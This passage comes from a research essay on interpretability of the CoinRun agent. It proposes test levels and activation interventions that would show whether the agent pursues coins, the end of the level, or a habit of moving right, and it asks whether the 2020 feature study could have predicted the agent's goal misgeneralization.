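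A coin on the left is an unfamiliar sight for the standard agent, so a fairer test would also place coins ahead of it, a little off its usual path. One could vary the length of the detour and compare each case with an invisible coin in the same place. Other levels could separate a goal of reaching the end from a habit:

| Test level | Goal of reaching the end | Habit of moving right | Several pulls, including one towards coins |
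|---|---|---|---|
| Coin slightly off the path ahead | ignores it | ignores it | fetches it if it is close enough |
| Coin in view behind an agent at the end wall | stays | stays | may turn back |
| Only route to the end first leads left | takes the route | gets stuck | depends on which pull is stronger |
| Mirrored level that ends on the left | goes left if it can recognise the end | goes right | depends on what is in view |

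We would learn more from these agents' success than from their failure. An agent that went left to reach the end would be hard to describe as merely following a habit. One that got stuck might still have the goal but lack the skill or memory to find the way, since training never required it to go left for long.

### Whether the 2020 features could have predicted the failure

A careful reader of the 2020 study could have seen that the failure was possible. Hilton and colleagues noted that the critic could divide the credit between coins and long walls in different ways, and their map of the coin feature contained no coins on the left. But the reader could have reached the same conclusion from the level generator's rules, without looking inside the network.

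The coin usually received positive attribution, so a reader might well have wrongly guessed that the agent was pursuing coins. The study did not report how the actor responded to the coin, and the agent's success on new levels did not reveal the mistake either. Hilton and colleagues asked whether features that people can't interpret might be a sign that a network will generalize badly, but in this case the misleading feature was easy to interpret.

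*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) describes the same problem with a made-up translation model. In its training data, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that makes the model choose masculine words could be responding to "doctor" or to "male", and no amount of such data can show which. The two interpretations make different predictions only for other sentences, such as one about a man who isn't a doctor. The equivalent case in CoinRun is a coin without an end wall.

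They argue that interpretations should predict failures before anyone observes them, and judge that none of four common families of methods yet meets all their standards. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* sets a similar standard, defining understanding a network partly as being able to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs. The 2020 study met a modest version of this standard for buzzsaws, because removing the buzzsaw feature had the effect its label implied, but it made no such prediction for the coin.

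Even without moved-coin levels, researchers could have tested in 2020 whether the agent was pursuing the coin. They could have set the coin feature to zero in ordinary frames and checked whether the action probabilities changed. They could also have copied a coin's activations to the left half of layer 2b and checked whether the agent became more likely to move left. In the toy actor, the first change lowers the probability of moving right from 98.7% to 98.2%, and the second leaves it at 98.2%. Similar results from the real network would have given good reason to expect the agent to run past a moved coin. The second test might instead have produced erratic behaviour, because the later layers had never received a coin signal on the left, but that would also have been a warning.
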